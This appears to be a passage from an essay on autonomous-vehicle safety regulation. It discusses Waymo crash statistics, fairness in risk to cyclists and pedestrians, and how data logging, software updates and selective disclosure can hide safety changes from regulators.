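The British consultation's only large body of results is the one already mentioned from Waymo's American robotaxis. Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, they had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles also found large differences, with 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Both sets of records cover much less driving than the fleet has done since.

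Driving 56.7 million miles does not show much about deaths. At the assumed American rate, that distance would involve about 0.7 deaths, so drivers no safer than average would have a 49% chance of covering it without a death.

Pedestrians and cyclists are both better off than with human drivers. Judged by fairness in improvement, the reductions in risk of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists are reasonably close. Fairness in outcome depends on how much risk remains for each group, which these percentages do not show. If cyclists started with five times the risk of pedestrians, they would now have more than eleven times as much.

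A comparison with human drivers can also hide what a company has changed. Suppose a software update makes the company's vehicles keep farther from oncoming traffic and closer to cyclists. The table shows hypothetical numbers of people injured per 100 million miles.

| | Human drivers | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 800 | 120 | 90 |
| Pedestrians | 100 | 8 | 8 |
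| Cyclists | 100 | 18 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 146 | 134 |
| Reduction against human drivers | | 85% | 87% |

The company can truthfully announce that its vehicles have become safer, even though cyclists' injuries have doubled. A separate figure for cyclists would still show 64% fewer injuries than with human drivers, so only a comparison with the previous version reveals the increase. But in a fleet of 100 cars driving 5 million miles a year, the doubling would mean roughly two injured cyclists a year instead of one, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance.

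Whether the update complies depends on what the policy promises. A rule that gives everyone's risk the same weight permits it, because the reduction in risk to occupants outweighs the increase for cyclists. The update would break a promise of fairness in improvement, since injuries are now 89% lower for occupants but only 64% lower for cyclists. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* therefore includes legal, regulatory and wider ethical questions, as well as net risk, in the decision on whether a vehicle is safe enough.

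### How compliance fails

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Untestable rule | Nobody can describe a test that the vehicle could fail, and the evidence consists of training courses and meeting minutes |
| Missing records | The company can give the time and place of a manoeuvre but not the alternatives the planner rejected |
| Software update | The vehicles' behaviour changes on a release date, but the safety case does not |
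| Selective disclosure | Groups or cities drop out of a yearly series, or percentages appear without the counts behind them |

Technical regulations, like ethics codes, can contain rules with no clear test. In September 2026, a British paper on the new UN regulation identified requirements that had no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that matched no requirement. Britain, which had helped to write the rules, asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. If a technical regulation can have these gaps, a promise to "respect all road users" has little chance of being tested unless somebody writes a test for it.

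Records that meet the legal minimum can still lack the information needed to check whether a vehicle followed the policy. Under the EU regulation, a vehicle must record events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre or a collision, with the time, the position, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. It does not have to record the trajectories it rejected or the people nearby. If a car swerves onto a pavement, the compulsory record will show when and where it did so, but not whether it could have braked instead. The vehicle must keep a record of deliberately crossing a lane marking only if it did so in the 30 seconds before certain events, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre. If a car habitually crosses solid lines to pass cyclists without incident, there may therefore be no compulsory record of it.

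Software updates can make an accurate safety case out of date. The EU regulation gives the approved software an identification number, but the number covers only software relevant to the approval. If a company lowered the weight for cyclists and considered the change irrelevant to the approval, it might leave the number unchanged. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through companies' own procedures for data, testing and change control, partly so that updated models would not need approval again. This would get improvements onto the road sooner, but regulators would depend more on each company's judgement of what has changed. Japan has warned that with end-to-end systems it can be hard to see how the model reached a decision, reproduce the behaviour or trace the cause of an accident. A company can reduce the problem by rerunning the same simulated passes before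 every release and reporting any change in the break-even weight.

Outsiders can detect some updates without the company's help. A cycling group with a camera beside a busy road could measure the gap AVs leave when passing cyclists. If the gaps typically vary by about 30 centimetres around their average, the group could estimate the change in the average to within about 8 centimetres by recording 100 passes before an update and 100 after it. Recording them would take days or weeks and would not require billions of miles of driving. The group could not work out the planner's weights from these measurements, but a regulator would have a reason to ask for them.

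Selective disclosure is the hardest failure to detect, because every published figure may be true. Waymo supplied the data for both the insurance study and its own crash comparison, so the two are less independent than they look. Compulsory reporting helps, though its scope can shrink. In 2026, NHTSA sought to renew its crash reporting requirements for three years in a streamlined form, to reduce the burden on companies and concentrate on safety-critical information. A single crash that injures nobody may matter little, but a hundred such crashes near cyclists would be an early sign of the shift in the table. A regulator can make selective disclosure harder by deciding before the year begins which groups, places and software versions a company must report on, because the company does not yet know which figures will look bad.
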